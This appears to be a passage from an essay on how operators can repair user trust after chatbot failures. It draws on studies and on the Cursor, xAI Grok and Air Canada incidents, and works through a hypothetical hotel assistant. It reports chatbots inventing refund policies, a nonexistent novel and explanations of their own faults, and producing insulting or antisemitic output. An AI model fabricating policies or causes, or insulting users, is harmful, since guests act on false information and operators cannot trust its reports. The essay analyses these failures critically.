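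An apology may work at first but become less effective after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. *Robot* (2023), the University of Michigan School of Information's account of the study, reports 240 participants and three mistakes.

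By the end, none of the four responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief in its benevolence but not in its ability or integrity, and denials did worst. People may have been right to doubt its ability, since it kept making mistakes. *When Robots Say No* adds that the mistakes may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them.

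Promises are riskier than apologies because the next failure breaks them. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes one experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a promise followed by a further failure reduced trust more than no response did. The hotel's assistant gets 70% of refund answers wrong, so if it promised to do better before it was fixed, it would have a 70% chance of breaking that promise on the next refund question.

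Trust is harder to repair after a failure of integrity, such as an insult, than after a failure of competence, such as a wrong answer. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) describes earlier work in which failures of integrity reduced trust in machines more than failures of competence did. It also notes that people give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour when judging someone's integrity. A week of polite replies may therefore do little to offset one insult, although the same run of correct answers would be good evidence that the assistant had become more accurate.

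There seems to be no experiment in which a language-model chatbot insults people repeatedly and then apologises or promises to stop. Meanwhile, *Chatbot apologies* (2025) offers some guidance, arguing on philosophical grounds that a chatbot cannot make a genuine moral apology because it lacks the long-term plans and relationships that moral agency requires. Better behaviour afterwards does not show a change of heart. After an insult, the apology and any commitment should come from a person at the hotel, who can decide to change the software and answer for that decision.

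### Trust that the system has not earned

The main objection to trust repair is that an apology can make people trust a chatbot that is as unreliable as before. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, come close to testing this. They had 150 people classify shapes and another 150 classify animals with a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time for the first ten images, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Before the last ten, most participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied its mistakes, promised to improve or said its model had been updated. The rest saw no message.

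Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale while the chatbot was performing poorly. The table shows how each message changed final trust compared with no message, calculated from the paper's comparisons between groups.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update message was significantly better than no message. Apologies did significantly better than denials, but their advantage over no message could be due to chance. One participant, who trusted the AI slightly less after its promise, said that "just because it said it would do better didn't mean that it would".

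The AI was equally accurate in every group, so trust cannot have been well calibrated in all of them. The update message is the most worrying because it raised trust above its starting level, although the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the beginning and people had since watched it fail badly. The "update" was just a message and a six-second pause to make it seem real, and the model did not change. The objection that words can raise trust beyond what performance supports is therefore right. Pareek and colleagues did not report whether the messages also changed how often people followed the AI's advice.

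Their participants' AI did improve after the message, from 20% to 80% accuracy. A company could send the same message without improving anything. Users may also imagine an improvement that nobody has announced. One of Drew's users took its correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the correction was part of the experiment's design.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in everyday use. The study analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. Among ChatGPT's own behaviours, apologies were the strongest predictor that a student would keep using it, while statements about what it couldn't do predicted the opposite. An operator that wants more usage would therefore have a reason to make its chatbot apologise often and admit its limits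 rarely. But ChatGPT typically apologised after a student had pointed out a mistake, and students who do that may already intend to continue, so the apologies may not have caused the continued use.

Repairing trust can also help users who trust a chatbot too little. After the incident, the hotel's guests rejected 360 correct answers, many about breakfast and parking, and they would benefit from trusting such answers again. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), who reviewed research on AI apologies, note that human apologies both comfort people and give them information. Comfort can raise trust in everything the chatbot writes, while information about what went wrong can raise trust in the reliable answers and lower it in the unreliable ones.

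Repairing trust is therefore legitimate if the operator has fixed the cause or if users learn where the fault remains. The table applies this condition to the hotel's 100 weekly refund questions. Its figures are based on the assumptions that guests go back to accepting 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones after a successful apology, and that a clear warning cuts both rates to 10%.

| What the hotel does | Right refund answers accepted | Wrong refund answers accepted |
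|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 30 | 35 of 70 |
| Apologises, fixes nothing | 24 of 30 | 49 of 70 |
| Apologises and warns guests about refund answers | 3 of 30 | 7 of 70 |
| Apologises and fixes the cause | 78 of 97 | 2 of 3 |

Apologising without fixing the fault misleads 14 more guests a week, although a trust survey would show a recovery. The warning should be temporary, because while it is in place guests who need an answer about refunds have to ask someone else. It is still far better than restoring their confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

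### Repair inside the organisation

The hotel can keep the assistant from repeating the invented policy by sending every refund question to the front desk, while leaving the rest of the assistant running. After an insult, it is safer to pause the whole assistant until someone has found the cause, because nobody knows which question might trigger another.

The hotel next needs to find the people affected. Suppose the assistant gave wrong refund answers for three weeks before anyone noticed. At 70 a week, that makes 210 guests, of whom about 147 believed what they read. The hotel can't tell which guests believed the answers, so it should write to all 210, starting with those who can still cancel for free because they have the most to gain from a quick correction.

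A chatbot that apologises only after users complain would miss most of its failures. In one conversation that Ammari and colleagues studied, ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left without complaining.

If a guest has already acted on a wrong answer, correcting it is not enough. Someone who cancelled because the assistant promised a refund needs the refund. Someone who wrongly believed she could not cancel may have kept a room she didn't want, and she will probably never complain because she doesn't know she had a choice. The hotel should look for both cases.

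An operator may help to restore trust by apologising, offering compensation or making structural changes before anyone demands it. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that these voluntary steps persuade people that the cause of the failure is unlikely to recur, and that people then see the offender as fairer and trust it more. This gives the operator another reason to make sure that the cause has gone.

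Before the assistant handles refunds again, an employee should repeat the questions that went wrong and then try new ones. If the assistant answers 100 varied refund questions without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 3%. Rare insults take far more testing to detect, and even 3,000 provocative test conversations without one would only show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. At 1,000 similar conversations a week, the assistant could still insult one guest a week, so the hotel should also have software check replies before guests see them.

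### A reply about a wrong cancellation policy

Suppose a guest returns to the chat two days after the assistant wrongly promised her free cancellation. The hotel has found the cause but has not finished fixing it. The assistant could send the following reply, one line at a time or as a single message.

| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "On Monday I told you that you could cancel free of charge. That was wrong, and I'm sorry." | Identifies the answer she should discard and accepts the blame |
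| "Your Saver Rate booking for 12 June is non-refundable (Cancellation policy, section 3)." | Corrects it with a rule she can check |
| "I gave you the terms for our Flexible Rate." | Explains what went wrong |
| "If you have already cancelled, the hotel will refund you in full. I can pass you to the front desk now." | Offers a remedy if she acted on the answer |
| "I still make mistakes about refunds, so please ask the front desk about those. This fault did not affect my answers about breakfast or parking." | Tells her where the fault remains and where it doesn't |

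The explanation has to come from the hotel's investigation, because a language model asked to explain itself may invent a plausible cause. The last line also needs evidence, so an employee should check the breakfast and parking answers before the hotel uses it. Once the refund answers pass their tests, the hotel can replace that line with the date of the repair.

The reply promises a refund, and the hotel can keep that promise whatever the software does. It does not promise that the assistant will never make another mistake.

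### A reply to an insulted guest

If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that people from her country steal towels, a named manager should write to her the same day, even if the hotel doesn't yet know the cause.

| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "This morning our assistant made an insulting remark about people from your country." | States what happened without repeating the insult |
| "It was wrong and unfair to you, and I am sorry." | Recognises the harm, with no "if you were offended" |
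| "The hotel chose to use this assistant, and we are responsible for what it writes." | Accepts the blame for the company |
| "We have switched it off while we find out why this happened. I will write to you by Friday with what we have learned." | Reports an action and makes a promise that the manager can keep |
| "You can reach me directly on this number for anything you need during your stay." | Gives her help that does not depend on the assistant |

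This reply doesn't mention the training data because the participants who read about stereotyped career advice preferred an apology that recognised the harm, and some took the technical explanation as an excuse. The cause belongs in Friday's message, together with what the hotel has changed.

A hotel manager could offer a free night as well as an apology, but not instead of one. Ashktorab and colleagues describe earlier research in which compensation alone produced more immediate satisfaction, while an apology that acknowledged and explained the failure did more for trust and willingness to return.

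### How three companies responded

The responses of Cursor, xAI and Air Canada differed in speed, explanation and remedy.

| | Speed | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, after its support bot invented a policy | A co-founder publicly corrected it soon after customers complained | A bug had caused the logouts that customers were asking about | Refunded the user who raised the problem, fixed the bug and labelled AI-written emails |
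| xAI, after Grok's antisemitic posts | Paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July; the faulty update had been live for 16 hours | Quoted the instructions that it blamed | Removed the code and said it would publish the new system prompt |
| Air Canada, after its chatbot invented a refund policy | Refused the customer's claim | Argued that the correct policy was on another page | About C$812, on a tribunal's order |

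Cursor's response comes closest to meeting the condition for legitimate repair. The bug explained the logouts but not why the bot had invented a rule about them, so customers had no assurance that the bot would not invent another. The labels partly made up for this by showing customers which emails to treat with more caution.

xAI gave the most detailed explanation, and publishing the prompt would let outsiders check part of it. But the explanation did not settle whether xAI had wanted a provocative chatbot. Removing the faulty lines was also no remedy for the people whom Grok had insulted.

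Air Canada's response was the weakest of the three. It paid only after a ruling, although it could have honoured a fairly small promise and corrected the chatbot.

None of these companies published figures on whether users' trust or reliance recovered, so their responses can't be compared for effectiveness. Some Cursor customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions over the invented rule. Cursor refunded the person who exposed it, but that did nothing for anyone else who had acted on it. The company might have found and helped others affected by searching its support emails.
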